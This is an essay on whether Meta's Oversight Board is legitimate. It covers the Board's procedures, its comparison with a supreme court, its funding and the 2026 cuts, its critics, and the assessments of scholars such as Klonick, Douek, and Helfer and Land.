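# Is Meta's Oversight Board legitimate? The critics, the scholars and the Board's replies

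## What the Board is, and why it was compared with a supreme court

The Oversight Board is a group of outside experts who review some of the decisions Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, makes about what people may post. Meta created the Board and pays for it through a trust. Its first members included former judges, law professors, journalists and a Nobel Peace Prize laureate. They chose their first cases in October 2020 and published their first rulings in January 2021. *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, the Board's review of its first five years, describes the Board as still the only body of its kind.

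The Board reviews Meta's content moderation, which means how a platform makes and enforces rules on what users may post. Meta makes millions of moderation decisions every day, and for years it gave little or no public explanation for them. People have disputed whether the Board deserves any authority over this work since before the Board existed. Journalists began calling it "Facebook's Supreme Court", while opponents called it a sham.

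### How a case moves

When Meta removes a post, the user must first appeal to Meta. If Meta stands by its decision, the user has fifteen days to ask the Oversight Board for a review, under the Board's bylaws (Oversight Board, 2025). Someone who reported a post that Meta left up has the same right. Meta can also refer cases itself. It is supposed to choose cases that are both significant (severe, large-scale or important to public debate) and difficult (with strong arguments both for keeping the post and for removing it).

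A committee of Board members picks the cases by majority vote, normally within ninety days. It sets its own criteria, and nobody has a right to have their case heard. The Board's staff then assign each case to five members, normally at random, with at least one from the region that the post mainly affects. The panel receives a written statement from the user, and a case history and justification from Meta. It can also question Meta and consult outside experts. Members deliberate in private, and all of them must vote. If they can't reach consensus, the majority decides, and the decision also sets out the dissent. The draft goes to the full Board, which can send the case to a new panel by majority vote.

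The Board aims to publish its decision within ninety days of announcing a case. Selecting the case can take ninety days before that, so a user can wait six months even when every deadline is met. If a post might cause urgent harm offline, Meta can ask for an expedited review, which is limited to thirty days. The Board can also issue a shorter summary decision when Meta admits that it got the post wrong and reverses itself.

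The Board judges Meta's decisions mostly by Meta's own standards. Under the charter published by the Oversight Board (2023), members decide whether Meta's action was consistent with its content policies and values, paying "particular attention" to human rights norms that protect free expression. In practice, they rely on international human rights law, applying to a company treaties that states wrote to govern themselves. They can order Meta to remove a post, restore it, or change its treatment, for instance by adding a warning screen. In *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views*, the Board decided that a deepfake of a local politician contained hate speech against refugees and overturned Meta's decision to leave it on Facebook.

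### What binds Meta

Meta has promised to carry out the ruling on the post itself within seven days, unless doing so could break the law. It must also look for "identical content with parallel context" (such as the same video posted to make the same point) and treat it the same way, but only where Meta finds it has the technical and operational capacity.

Meta has promised to obey the Board's rulings only on the post under review and its close copies. With a ruling, members may also make recommendations about Meta's rules or the systems that enforce them. Meta must respond to these publicly within sixty days but may reject them. The same goes for policy advisory opinions, the longer documents that the Board writes when Meta asks for guidance on a general policy, such as its removal of COVID-19 misinformation.

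The charter calls the Board's rulings binding but doesn't specify any way to enforce them, as the legal scholar Evelyn Douek points out in *The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy* (2024). Douek writes that the rulings are binding "only insofar and for as long as Meta" agrees that they are.

### Where the idea came from

The comparison with a supreme court is older than the Board. Noah Feldman, a constitutional lawyer at Harvard, had just published a biography of James Madison, a principal author of the US constitution, when he went to stay with his friend Sheryl Sandberg, then Meta's second-in-command. That was in 2017, according to the host of GovAI's *Noah Feldman, Sophie-Charlotte Fischer, and Gillian Hadfield on the Design of Facebook's Oversight Board*. Feldman's own account, which Kate Klonick reported for *The New Yorker* and NextDraft's *Social Order* reprinted,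 has him on a bicycle when "it suddenly hit me: Facebook needs a Supreme Court." He wrote a memo proposing "quasi-legal systems" for social media companies, and predicted that real courts would one day cite their opinions. (Something a little like this has happened. The Israeli Supreme Court, Douek notes, has mentioned the Board in a judgment, as an example of the due process that Meta offers its users.)

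Feldman pitched the plan to Meta in January 2018. The company took him on as an adviser, according to Harvard Law School's *Harvard Law professor plays instrumental role in creation of Facebook's content oversight board*. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, raised the idea publicly in an interview with Vox on 2 April 2018. CNN's *3 takeaways from Mark Zuckerberg's interview with Vox* (2018) reports that he conceded users had no real way to appeal when Meta took down a post, and said any good democratic system needs one. He also made the comparison that stuck: "You can imagine some sort of structure, almost like a Supreme Court". The Columbia Journalism Review printed a fuller version of the quote, in which independent people from outside the company would sit on this body and make the final decision on acceptable speech.

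Zuckerberg announced firm plans that November. Meta published a draft charter in January 2019, the final charter in September and the bylaws in January 2020, according to a timeline by the legal-affairs site Lawfare. Meta named the first members in May 2020. It had chosen the co-chairs itself and the other members jointly with the co-chairs. A committee of the Board now proposes new members, and the trustees appoint them.

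Douek thinks it "surely no coincidence" that the interview came just over a week before Zuckerberg's first hearing in Congress, when Meta was facing criticism over Russian influence operations and the Cambridge Analytica data scandal. That may be right, but Feldman had pitched the idea more than two months before the interview, so the timing helps explain why Zuckerberg spoke when he did more than why Meta liked the idea. The memos are better evidence of Meta's reasons. Feldman wanted the new body to be a counterweight to censorship. He also argued that a public, court-like design would "capture the legitimacy benefits of decisional independence", and that its decisions would be widely seen as legitimate.

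### Two senses of legitimacy

"Legitimate" can mean two things here, and people arguing about the Board often switch between them. An institution has sociological legitimacy if people accept that it is entitled to decide. Douek quotes the psychologist Tom Tyler, who holds that an authority has legitimacy when others feel obliged to defer to it voluntarily, without threats or bribes. An institution has normative legitimacy if it deserves that acceptance. Anyone who claims that it does has to state the standard they are using, such as fair procedure or the consent of the people it governs.

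A town court whose judges secretly take bribes has no normative legitimacy. But as long as nobody finds out, people bring their disputes to it and abide by the results, so it has plenty of sociological legitimacy. If the scandal breaks and honest judges replace the corrupt ones, the court may deserve people's trust for the first time but no longer have it.

When Feldman hoped that people would understand the decisions as legitimate, he was talking about public acceptance. The name matters here because courts in many countries have built up public acceptance over generations, and a new body that people think of as a court can benefit from that acceptance before anyone has checked whether it deserves to.

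### How well the comparison holds

Parts of the comparison with a supreme court hold rather well. Like the US Supreme Court, the Board chooses which appeals to hear, and looks for those most likely to guide later decisions. Members publish their reasons, including dissents. They cite their earlier rulings, which under the charter they should treat as "highly persuasive" when the facts and policies are similar. Trustees may remove a member for breaking the code of conduct, but not for how the member decided a case. An early essay, Verfassungsblog's *Constitutional Review via Facebook's Oversight Board* (2021), described the Board as essentially an adjudicator and said that platform governance had had its *Marbury v. Madison*, the 1803 case in which the US Supreme Court claimed the power to strike down acts of Congress.

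A law stops having effect when a supreme court strikes it down, but the Board cannot strike down Meta's rules. If it finds that a rule conflicts with human rights law, it can reverse the decision on the post under review and recommend a new rule, but the old rule stays until Meta changes it. Meta writes the rules, rather than a legislature, and users have no vote on who writes them.

Unlike a supreme court, the Board has no lower courts beneath it. A supreme court's ruling immediately changes what hundreds of lower-court judges do. The Board sits above Meta's human reviewers and automated filters, but its precedents are addressed to its own later panels, not to them. Meta undertakes only to take the Board's rulings into account when it refines policy. In Tech Policy Press' *The Sunday Show a conversation with evelyn douek*, Douek objects to the whole picture of content moderation as a kind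 of constitutional system. She says that lawyers faced with speech questions think at once of the First Amendment and the offline justice system, and that moderation doesn't work that way.

The Board's lack of enforcement power sets it apart from a supreme court less than it seems to, because supreme courts generally cannot enforce their own judgments either and also depend on other people's habit of obeying. But a government that defies its supreme court breaks the law, and citizens, lower judges and officials can all say so. If Meta ignored the Board, it would break a public promise. That might be embarrassing, and a company that set up the Board to win back trust has some reason to avoid embarrassment, but this is a weaker guarantee than a legal duty.

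I think the most serious difference between the Board and a court is that Meta is both the Board's founder and the party under review.

A court's independence is easiest to believe in when neither party set up the court. Meta drafted the Board's founding documents, appoints the trustees, supplies most of the evidence, and may refuse requests for information it considers unnecessary. Under the 2025 bylaws, users do not yet see the justification Meta gives the panel, so they cannot answer it. Meta is to share it "once technically feasible".

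Control over the Board's procedure also differs from the original plan. In *Establishing Structure and Governance for an Independent Oversight Board*, which announced the charter in 2019, Meta's director of governance, Brent Harris, wrote that "ultimately the board alone will have the ability to change" the bylaws. Under the 2025 bylaws, members cannot change the rules on case review without Meta's consent, while Meta can rewrite the article on users' appeals after consulting the Board, as long as the trust's managers agree. Members have one real veto, because Meta needs two-thirds of them to agree before it can use the article on its own duties to take away a power the Board already has.

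The Board also differs from a supreme court in smaller ways. Its panel members stay anonymous for their safety, whereas supreme court judges sign their opinions. US federal courts refuse to give advisory opinions, but the Board writes them at Meta's request. In October 2026 the Oversight Board's co-chairs (2026) used a public statement, not a ruling, to comment on Meta's handling of the "No Kings" Instagram account and of elections in Brazil and elsewhere. Such statements are ordinary work for a watchdog, but a judge would have to justify making one.

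Helfer and Land (2023), in *The Meta Oversight Board's Human Rights Future*, describe the Board as "not quite a corporate entity and not really a court", which seems about right. Anupam Chander (2019), in *A Facebook Supreme Court?*, saw that Meta was borrowing the apparatus of government but still wanted the Board to exist. He adapted Churchill's line on democracy to call the plan "the worst idea, except for all the others".

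### What the comparison did for Meta

In *Constitutional metaphors*, Cowls, Darius and colleagues (2024) traced the rise of the "supreme court" description through news coverage and assessed how well it fit the Board. They conclude that uncritical use of the phrase hides the Board's true scope and purpose. Their larger criticism is that it transfers a supreme court's political legitimacy to a different type of body, which they regard as a threat to responsible governance of platforms. The label has lasted, and the Pakistani newspaper Dawn still reported it as a common name for the Board after Facebook had become Meta. News coverage is good evidence of how far the phrase has spread, but it would take evidence about readers to show whether the phrase made them trust Meta more.

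Rachel Griffin made the political complaint more bluntly in the Hertie School's *Metaphors matter* (2021), weeks after the first rulings. She argued that calling the Board a court helps Meta's public relations and draws attention away from more relevant research.

Tiedeke and Fertmann (2024), in *A Love Triangle?*, take up that second worry, about how the analogy affects scholars. They argue that a metaphor shapes which questions researchers ask. Someone who starts by thinking of the Board as a court will ask whether it is a good one, and may be disappointed when it fails to meet a standard it was not designed for. They find that even sceptics struggle to avoid the vocabulary, and cite a critic of the metaphor who still calls the members "judges". They propose describing what the Board does instead of debating what it is, by mapping how the Board, Meta and international human rights institutions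 cite, answer or ignore one another. They are looking for what they call semantic authority, the capacity to make claims about human rights that others recognise and can hardly avoid. An institution can have that authority without being justified in having it, and Tiedeke and Fertmann decline to judge the Board's legitimacy, which they consider premature.

Douek had blamed scholars and lawmakers for spreading the court-like picture of content moderation. In *Juridical Discourse for Platforms*, Thomas Kadri (2022) also blames the platforms, accusing them of promoting it for their own gain. He argues that the language has legitimised and empowered the Board, and that it helps companies resist regulation that would serve the public better. Zuckerberg's interview is an obvious example of a platform promoting this picture. The charter is a less clear example because it never uses the word "court",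 but its references to cases, panels and "precedential value" readily suggest one.

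## The view that the Board is a front for Meta

The Board's harshest critics think Meta settled everything important before the first members started work. Meta wrote the rules, funds the Board and helped choose its first members. It let them rule on individual posts but kept control of its most consequential decisions, such as which posts its algorithms promote. In the critics' view, Meta gives up little when the Board tells it to restore a photograph, and in return it can point to a panel of judges and professors whenever somebody proposes a law to regulate it. They think an honest Board serves Meta better than a corrupt one would, because nobody would take a corrupt one seriously.

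The Board could still be a front for Meta even if its members vote as they please. Douek, who thinks they do, compares Meta to authoritarian governments that allow their courts some independence but keep them from ruling on whatever matters to the regime. Better tests are whether Meta can put pressure on the members, whether the Board's remit has grown, and whether lawmakers have held back from regulating Meta because the Board exists.

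### The rival board

On 25 September 2020, before the Board had taken a case, a group of Meta's critics launched the "Real Facebook Oversight Board". The Citizens, a British advocacy group, set it up, according to Rappler. The Citizens' founder, the journalist Carole Cadwalladr, was known for exposing the Cambridge Analytica scandal. About 25 people joined, including Shoshana Zuboff, who wrote *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*, and the Philippine journalist Maria Ressa. Axios' *Facebook critics take on its Oversight Board* (2020) also lists Rashad Robinson and Jonathan Greenblatt, two leaders of an advertising boycott against Meta. Other members included Roger McNamee, an early investor in the company, and Yael Eisenstat, who had run its election integrity work on political advertising.

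Cadwalladr called the rival group "an emergency response", in a quote that Engadget took from NBC News. The US election was on 3 November, and the official Board was unlikely to rule on anything connected with it. CTech's *Facebook's Shadow* reported that the rival group promised to move faster and to concentrate on voter suppression, election security and misinformation. Members planned to broadcast their meetings on Facebook every week.

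None of this would bind Meta. NBC News reported that Cadwalladr saw the group as a "brain trust" that would examine Meta's decisions in public. The campaign's provocative name soon led the company hosting its website to take the site down. The group carried on, and the Columbia Journalism Review wrote that it was having some success drawing attention to the official Board's limits, partly because those limits were "very real".

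### Other critics, other complaints

*Move Slow and Fake Things*, published by the campaign group Accountable Tech in June 2020, argues that Meta benefited from the Board before it existed. Meta had said it would name members in 2019 and that they would start hearing cases in early 2020, but it named nobody until May 2020. In February 2020, with no members yet named, Zuckerberg cited the Board in an opinion piece about regulating technology companies. The group concluded that by promising the Board he had "successfully staved off existential threats to his empire". Its timeline shows Zuckerberg using the Board as a talking point, but not that any legislator backed off because of it.

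McNamee and Ressa raised the same worry in *Time* in January 2021, three weeks after the attack on the US Capitol. In their headline, they called the Board a sham and said the answer to the riot was to regulate social media. Douek records that they also called the Board "a McGuffin", an object that everyone in a film chases but that hardly matters in itself. They objected that debating the Board takes time away from work on a law.

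In *Wired* that April, Jessica González and Carmen Scurato called the Board "dysfunctional by design" and urged all its members to resign. If the design is at fault, recruiting better members won't fix it, and the most useful thing the current members can do is stop lending it their reputations.

Hendrix and Ghosh (2020), in *Facebook's Oversight Board Just Announced Its First Cases*, worried that the Board would take the blame for decisions that Meta had always made and answered for itself. They thought reform was possible, and wanted Meta to accept binding policy advice, reveal how its moderation algorithms work and send the Board the disputes that the public cared about most. Without such changes, they considered the Board "corporate propaganda". They also reported a complaint that Meta controls which cases the Board hears. This is only partly true, because the Board's own committee picks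 the cases, but Meta decides which kinds of case are eligible.

Current Affairs' *Why We Should All Fear Facebook's Oversight Board* makes nearly the opposite complaint, that the Board is a powerful "private government" that nobody elected and whose Meta-appointed trustees can veto new members. Making the Board more independent would answer most of the other critics but not this one, because even a fully independent Board would govern people who had no say in choosing it.

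### Who pays

Meta committed $130 million to the Board's trust in 2019 and added $150 million in 2022. In 2024 it promised at least $30 million a year for three years, according to Reuters.

The trust is irrevocable, so Meta can't take the money back when it dislikes a ruling. It also can't dismiss a member, because only the trustees can. Douek considers these protections robust. But they cover only the money already in the trust, and the Board will eventually need more. Accountable Tech raised this problem in 2020, when Meta was promising to fund the first six years, and quoted CNBC's conclusion that Meta "can just let the board die" afterwards.

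Six years later this had become a real possibility. In spring 2026, Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reported that Meta had cut the Board's funding significantly, signalled more cuts for 2027 and 2028, and told members it might pay nothing after that. Staff were expecting layoffs. Meta was also sending the Board fewer cases and policy questions. One option was to break with Meta and have the trust set up a new body to do similar work for other platforms.

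Tech Brew's *Meta may cut the cord on its "supreme court"* (2026) cites Platformer's sources, who said that ending all funding wasn't Meta's preferred option. But they also said it was unclear what the Board would have to change to get more money. A funder in that position has influence, even if its earlier gifts were irrevocable.

The immediate danger passed on 28 May, when the Board announced that Meta would pay another $13 million to keep it running through 2028. That is less than half of what Meta had promised for a single year in 2024, though it comes on top of whatever the trust still holds. In *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding*, Carozza, the Board's co-chair, praised Meta's "leadership" in supporting a level of scrutiny that other companies "have not yet embraced". He has a point about the other companies, but the praise is awkward coming from a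 leader of the body that oversees Meta.

The Board kept criticizing Meta, though. A week later it published a decision that raised "serious questions" about how Meta responds to threats of violence. In October the co-chairs accused Meta of "recurring enforcement failures" in its work on elections. If financial pressure has an effect, it is more likely to influence which cases the Board chooses. Outsiders would struggle to see this because the committee can pass over an awkward appeal without explaining why.

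### What Meta told the Board about cross-check

The Board also depends on Meta for information. As Douek recounts, Meta misled the Board about cross-check, a special review meant to stop moderators from wrongly removing prominent users' posts. The programme began as quality control and grew to cover millions of accounts. Meta separately gave the Board wrong figures for how often it had made exceptions for newsworthy posts.

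The Board's co-chairs complained publicly in September 2021 that Meta had not been fully forthcoming. On 28 September Meta asked the Board for a policy advisory opinion on cross-check. In October the Board announced a meeting with Frances Haugen, a Meta whistleblower, but it never revealed what she said. The Board delivered its opinion in December 2022 and criticised Meta for putting its corporate interests ahead of its human rights commitments. Verfassungsblog's *Articulating Legitimacy through Policy Recommendations* (2022) found the opinion direct, but argued that the Board's design repeats some of the choices the Board condemned.

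The affair supports the critics on one point, which is that members can ask Meta questions but can't make it answer. If Meta misleads them, the most they can do is rebuke it in public. By the Board's count, Meta fully answered 86% of their questions in 2022, but members can't easily check whether the answers are true. In October 2026 the Oversight Board's co-chairs were still asking why Meta had not put the accounts of "No Kings", a US protest movement, under cross-check before it wrongly removed them.

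But a front would not have made a scandal of it. The members had resisted Meta from the beginning. In one of the Board's first cases, about a breast cancer post, Meta restored the post and then argued there was nothing left to decide. The panel refused to drop the case, because otherwise Meta could escape review by correcting any mistake the Board found. Douek concludes that Meta has not captured the Board, and that the Board's first few years "largely dispelled" the fear that capture was inevitable. She wrote in 2024, before the funding cuts, but I think her conclusion still holds.

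### What the Board may look at

At first, users could appeal to the Board only if Meta had taken their post down. Yet many of Meta's worst scandals were about posts it had left up. Accountable Tech quotes a *Washington Post* editorial that cites hate speech in Myanmar and a video doctored to make the US politician Nancy Pelosi look drunk. Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global affairs, said in June 2020 that the limit was mainly for technical reasons and that he couldn't say when it would change. In April 2021, Meta opened the Board to appeals about posts it had left up.

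The other exclusions lasted longer. They covered Meta's decisions about accounts, advertising, groups and events, everything on WhatsApp and Messenger, and the ranking of posts. Ranking matters most to the critics because it determines how many people see a post. Douek noticed before the Board opened that excluding it creates a loophole. Instead of removing a troublesome post, Meta can rank it so low that hardly anyone sees it, which leaves the Board no removal to review.

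Alan Rusbridger, a former editor of *The Guardian*, acknowledged the Board's narrow scope when he explained why he was joining it. In Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Why I'm joining Facebook's Oversight Board*, he cites Ghosh's view that somebody should also oversee Meta's use of data, its acquisitions and its algorithms. He argues that Meta is at the centre of several crises, including ones in journalism and free expression, and needs outside oversight. That is a good reason to prefer a narrow Board to none, but the criticism of its scope still stands.

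In 2026 the Board ruled for the first time on a permanent account ban. The owner of an Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers had posted pictures of a female journalist with a bullseye over her face, and Meta had disabled the account. Meta's *Account Ban for Targeting Public Figures* (2026) records that the company referred the case itself. The Board upheld the ban in June, but it also found that Meta had been slow to review the threats, that its rules on bans were unclear, and that it had no intermediate penalty, such as a long suspension, for severe violations.

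The Oversight Board's *Board Upholds Ban in First Accounts Case* describes the case as "piloting an extension of its mandate". Users clearly wanted one, since the case drew more than 750 public comments, about three times as many as all the Board's cases together had drawn in the second half of 2023. But the pilot began with Meta's referral, not with an appeal from the banned user. As with Donald Trump's suspension, which Meta referred in January 2021, the Board could consider the account because Meta invited it to.

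### January 2025

In January 2025 Meta replaced professional fact-checkers in the United States with community notes, which are corrections that users write themselves. It also loosened its rules on hate speech. Meta had said it wanted a Board for hard questions like these about speech, but Engadget's *Oversight Board tells Meta expanding Community Notes outside of US* reports that it didn't consult the Board.

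Ben Wyskida, a spokesperson for the Real Facebook Oversight Board, responded that the official Board's members "should resign en masse" and said Meta had "sidelined, ignored, and marginalized" them. The Citizens' *What does Meta's Oversight Board even do?* reprints his remarks from *Fast Company*. It is unclear whether his group is still active.

Meta did later ask the Board for advice on a narrower question, namely what to consider when deciding whether to leave a country out of its planned expansion of community notes. In a 15,000-word opinion in March 2026, the Board warned of "significant human rights risks" in repressive countries, in conflicts and around some elections. MLex's *Meta warned that community notes may fall short in tackling misinformation* (2026) reported that the Board also doubted that the notes could work as the main defence against misinformation. The Board did not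 judge Meta's decision to end fact-checking in the United States. Buenos Aires Times' *Meta tests fact-check replacement in Latin America* (2026) reported that Meta began testing the notes in 16 Latin American countries in September, a step towards replacing fact-checkers there.

This episode is the best evidence that the Board has no power over Meta's largest decisions. It fits less well with the idea that Meta uses the Board as cover. A company that wanted cover would have sought the Board's approval first, or at least shared the blame with it. Meta seems to have decided it needed neither, and the funding cuts a year later suggest the same.

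### Whether the Board has held up the law

The critics' most serious charge is that the Board delays regulation. Meta hoped to influence lawmakers. Zuckerberg cited the Board as an example of the kind of regulation lawmakers should consider, and Meta's representatives mentioned it in hearings before Congress.

Many lawmakers regulated platforms anyway. Douek lists laws in Texas and Florida that require platforms to give users notice, reasons and an appeal, and an Indian regulation that created government-appointed appeal committees. The EU passed its Digital Services Act in 2022, which lets users take disputes to certified outside bodies. Members of Congress have also used the Board against Meta. In December 2021 Senator Amy Klobuchar and colleagues criticised the company for rejecting recommendations from "its own Oversight Board".

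It is hard to find a law that the Board stopped. That doesn't prove the Board had no effect, because nobody can say what Congress would have done without it. The Board has even expressed interest in a formal role under the Digital Services Act, which would give it some authority that didn't come from Meta.

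## Klonick, Douek and other scholars: from qualified hope to "empty promise"

Kate Klonick's *The Facebook Oversight Board* (2020), a study for the *Yale Law Journal*, gives the closest look at how Meta built the Board. Klonick spent hundreds of hours with the Meta team that designed it. She took no money from the company, signed no nondisclosure agreement and insisted on the right to record every interview. When she asked why Meta had let her in, it told her that nobody else had asked. She suspected that Meta also hoped an outsider's study would win over the academics and commentators whose approval the Board would need.

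Klonick judged the Board's independence in three parts. Writing six years before the funding cuts of 2026, she thought the irrevocable trust protected the Board's money well. She was fairly confident that members could think for themselves, since Meta would eventually have no part in choosing new ones. But she worried that Meta kept prolonging its role in choosing the first group, and that it could fill the Board's time with its own urgent referrals. She considered the Board's power over its own remit the weakest part. The charter had described that remit broadly, but the bylaws had narrowed it, and only Meta could widen it.

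Even so, she saw the Board as a step towards giving users a part in how Meta governs them. Before the Board existed, users had the best chance of getting a post restored if they knew a Meta employee, a campaigner with contacts there or a journalist. Her example is the Vietnam War photograph of a naked girl fleeing napalm. Meta had removed it thousands of times before September 2016, when it removed a well-connected user's copy and the press took up the case. An appeal open to everyone would make connections matter less. Groups could also file many appeals about the same rule and, if the Board took one, argue against the rule itself.

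Klonick thought it unrealistic to hope for democratic accountability and expected "participatory empowerment" instead, meaning that users would take part without being in charge. Users got a procedure, but no guaranteed right to free expression and no say in the Board's own rules. Her study went to press before Meta had named any members, so she could judge only the plans.

### What Douek hoped for

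Evelyn Douek, whom Klonick thanks as her project's outside critic, had already proposed a narrower test in *Facebook's 'Oversight Board'* (Douek 2019). She argued that the Board would hear too few cases to give users due process and couldn't produce rules on speech that the whole world would accept. But it could expose weak points in the way Meta makes its rules, such as blind spots and inertia, and it could explain its reasoning in public. People who disagree deeply about speech will never all like the same rule, but they may accept one they dislike if somebody has explained it properly.

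By 2024 Douek had studied the Board's decisions through June 2023. She gave the Board some credit for exposing Meta's failings but very little for its reasoning.

The Board discovered that Meta had mislaid an internal policy for three years, and it pushed Meta to translate its rules into Punjabi. Douek thinks the company shouldn't have needed telling about such simple failings. Other reforms impressed her more. At the Board's urging, Meta commissioned an independent review of its moderation in Israel and Palestine, which found unintentional bias that had harmed Palestinian and Arabic-speaking users. Meta also agreed to tell users when it removed their posts at a government's informal request. Campaigners had raised both issues for years without success.

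She also thinks the members showed independence by making international human rights law their main authority, which the charter didn't require. In a 2021 case about protests in Russia, they overturned a content removal because Meta's written rule fell short of that law.

### Rulings without reasons

The Board asks three questions from human rights law: whether a rule is clear and public, whether it serves a legitimate aim, and whether the restriction is necessary and proportionate. Lawyers developed these questions for governments, which can fine or jail people. Meta can't do that, but it can cover a post with a warning or quietly shrink its audience, and it has business and speech interests of its own. Somebody therefore has to work out which limits on governments should also apply to a company, and why. In one of its first rulings, the Board called this its "principal task", but Douek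 says the Board never really attempted it.

Her examples include the ruling on Zwarte Piet, a character in Dutch festivities whom people play in blackface. The majority let Meta ban such images while accepting that human rights law wouldn't allow a general ban by a state. They cited evidence that the stereotype harms Black people, but a state could cite the same evidence, so that evidence can't explain why Meta may go further than a state.

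The rulings on warning screens, which hide a picture until the user clicks through, are even harder to follow. In June 2022 the Board approved one for a graphic video of a wounded body in Sudan, finding that the screen protected the dignity of the person shown and placed no "undue burden" on people who wanted to watch.

Five months later the Board ruled on a post that compared the Russian army in Ukraine to Nazis. The post quoted a poem and included a photo of what looked like a corpse, face down in a street. This time the majority decided that a warning screen "inhibits freedom of expression" and wasn't necessary, because the photo showed no clear signs of violence. They cited the Sudan ruling but didn't discuss it. A minority thought Meta was entitled to be cautious.

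In June 2023 the Board approved another warning screen, for a video of Armenian prisoners of war and casualties. It acknowledged the tension with its Russian poem ruling, but did little to explain it beyond suggesting that the earlier picture was less graphic.

Douek doesn't claim that these rulings necessarily contradict each other. A patient reader could infer a rule from them, perhaps that Meta may put a warning over visible injuries but not over a body that shows none. But readers have to work this out for themselves, and a moderator looking at a body under a bloodstained sheet would still have to guess. The majority in the Russian case also didn't explain why human rights law should stop a private company from warning people before they see an apparent murder victim. No human rights authority had considered the question, so the majority had no precedent and needed its own argument.

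Different panels decided these cases, which may explain some of the drift. Members also don't sign their opinions, so a poor opinion doesn't hurt any member's reputation.

### Measuring the wrong thing

The Board tracks whether Meta carries out its recommendations, but Douek wants to know what effect they have. If Meta adds a definition of "non-medical drugs" to its rules, for example, she asks whether users understand the rules better and whether anyone speaks more freely or comes to less harm. In 2023 the Board reported that Meta was sending more posts to human reviewers because of the Board's advice. Douek replied that this alone is a benefit only if you value procedure for its own sake.

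She admits that better measurement would be hard. Researchers still disagree about what hate speech laws achieve, even though countries have had them for decades. But the Board hasn't said what it would count as success. By mid-2023 it had concluded only eight times that a post should come down. That looks like a good record to someone who thinks, as Feldman did, that Meta's main fault is removing too much, and like a failure to someone who thinks Meta leaves up too much abuse.

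### Hard questions sent back to Meta

In January 2021, after the attack on the US Capitol, Meta suspended Donald Trump and asked the Board to review its decision. Almost 10,000 people sent comments. In May the Board upheld the suspension but criticised the way Meta had reached it. It left open whether Trump could come back and gave the company six months to decide again.

Zuckerberg had promised that people outside Meta would make the final judgement, but the Board handed the decision back to Meta. Appeal courts often return a case when the first decision followed a bad procedure, so the ruling wasn't absurd. Douek calls it both politically deft and "an abdication of duty". A clear answer either way would have caused outrage, and Meta might have defied it. The Board also recommended that Meta investigate its own part in spreading the false story of election fraud, but Meta declined to do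 so in any meaningful way.

The COVID-19 opinion followed a similar course. In July 2022 Meta asked whether it should keep removing false claims about the disease now that the pandemic had changed. Nine months later, the Board advised it to keep the policy for now and to start reassessing each of the 80 claims it was removing, with advice from a wider range of people. Douek points out that Meta had more or less asked the Board to do that reassessment itself. The Board also ignored one of its first rulings, which had restored a post containing COVID-19 misinformation because the possible harm wasn't "imminent" enough.

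She found the same habit in a quieter dispute. In January 2023 the Board told Meta to study how its nudity ban affected people's rights and then write "clear, objective, rights-respecting criteria". She had thought writing such criteria was the Board's job.

The Board has since given some clearer answers, such as upholding the account ban in 2026, though few people would call that a hard case.

### Why caution pays

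Douek blames these habits on the Board's position. Meta can stop obeying the Board at any time, so the members' best protection is public support, and they have to look tough to win it. But if they're too tough, Meta may ignore them anyway. The Board then looks weak and loses support, and Meta can ignore the next ruling even more easily. One member told NBC News of the fear that "if we play too hardball, they may shut us out entirely".

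The Board's safest course is to criticize Meta's procedures and leave the difficult decision to Meta. That gives journalists a rebuke to report and Meta an order it can accept.

Douek borrows part of this account from Martin Shapiro, a scholar of courts under authoritarian rule. A court loses people's respect if it never challenges the regime, or if it challenges the regime so boldly that the regime ignores it. A court that gets the balance right keeps their respect, but the regime gains some too, because the court is part of it. By the same logic, every sensible ruling from the Board makes Meta look better governed.

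The theory fits the rulings, but so does a simpler explanation. Five people who disagree about Trump may still agree that Meta's procedure was poor, so a panel looking for consensus will tend to rule on procedure even if none of its members is worried about Meta's reaction. Douek also accepts that nobody can know how a bolder Board would have fared.

Her theory did produce a prediction that has held up. She warned in 2024 that if members kept dodging hard questions, Meta would stop sending them to the Board. Meta didn't consult the Board about its overhaul of moderation in January 2025, and by 2026 it was referring fewer cases and policy questions. But American politics had also changed a good deal by then, so the Board's timidity may have had little to do with Meta's behavior.

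Meanwhile, the Board had gained acceptance. Legal databases carried its decisions, the UN's human rights office praised its work, and scholars analysed its rulings much as they would a court's. Douek concludes that acceptance is a poor measure of success, because the Board won it while neglecting what she considers its central task. Lawyers, academics and journalists are reassured when a body gives reasons and hears appeals, and seldom ask whether doing so improves anything.

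Meta seems to have gained little of this respect. Douek notes that it drew about as much criticism for readmitting Trump as Twitter and YouTube did, although neither had gone through a similar process. This counts against the idea that the Board makes Meta look good.

### Patience or avoidance

Laurence Helfer and Molly Land are much less troubled by the Board's weakness. In *The Meta Oversight Board's Human Rights Future*, they compare it with international human rights tribunals, among which they count the European Court of Human Rights and the UN committees that monitor treaties. (Helfer was a member of one, the UN Human Rights Committee, when they wrote.) States create these tribunals, limit what they may hear, often treat their advice as optional, and can underfund them. Helfer and Land argue that when such a body is new, the choice is often between a weak one and none at all. Twitter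 had a council of outside advisers with no binding power, and the company disbanded it.

Several tribunals grew stronger anyway. The Human Rights Committee's rulings on individual complaints don't bind states, but it appointed someone to check whether states complied and published what it learned. The European Court came to treat its interim orders as binding, although states had regarded them as recommendations. Tribunals also adopt ideas from one another. In 1986 a UN expert argued that rape can be a form of torture, and within twelve years four international bodies had reached similar conclusions.

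If the Board is like these tribunals, it should choose carefully when to confront Meta, and the Russian poem case looks like a success. In May 2022 Meta withdrew a request for advice about posts on the war in Ukraine, apparently out of concern for its staff in Russia. The Board said it was disappointed but did not pursue the matter, which critics saw as weakness. Two months later it accepted a user's appeal over the poem, and it used that case to recommend that Meta's rules take account of unlawful military intervention. Helfer and Land call this "strategically astute".

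Their disagreement with Douek is partly about standards, so both views can be right. Helfer and Land compare the Board with tribunals at the same age and find its record impressive, while Douek compares it with the job it was set up to do and says being better than nothing is a low bar.

Helfer and Land do contradict Douek about the Board's reasoning. They think the Board has clarified, often in detail, how human rights standards apply to content moderation, while Douek says it has not clarified Meta's obligations at all. She overstates her case, because the rulings contain a lot of detail about particular rules, but she is right about the central question of how Meta's obligations differ from a state's. In the passages Helfer and Land quote on this, the Board mostly says that Meta may remove more content, without explaining why. Helfer and Land themselves worry that governments could misuse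 such statements to defend censorship, and a fuller explanation would make that harder.

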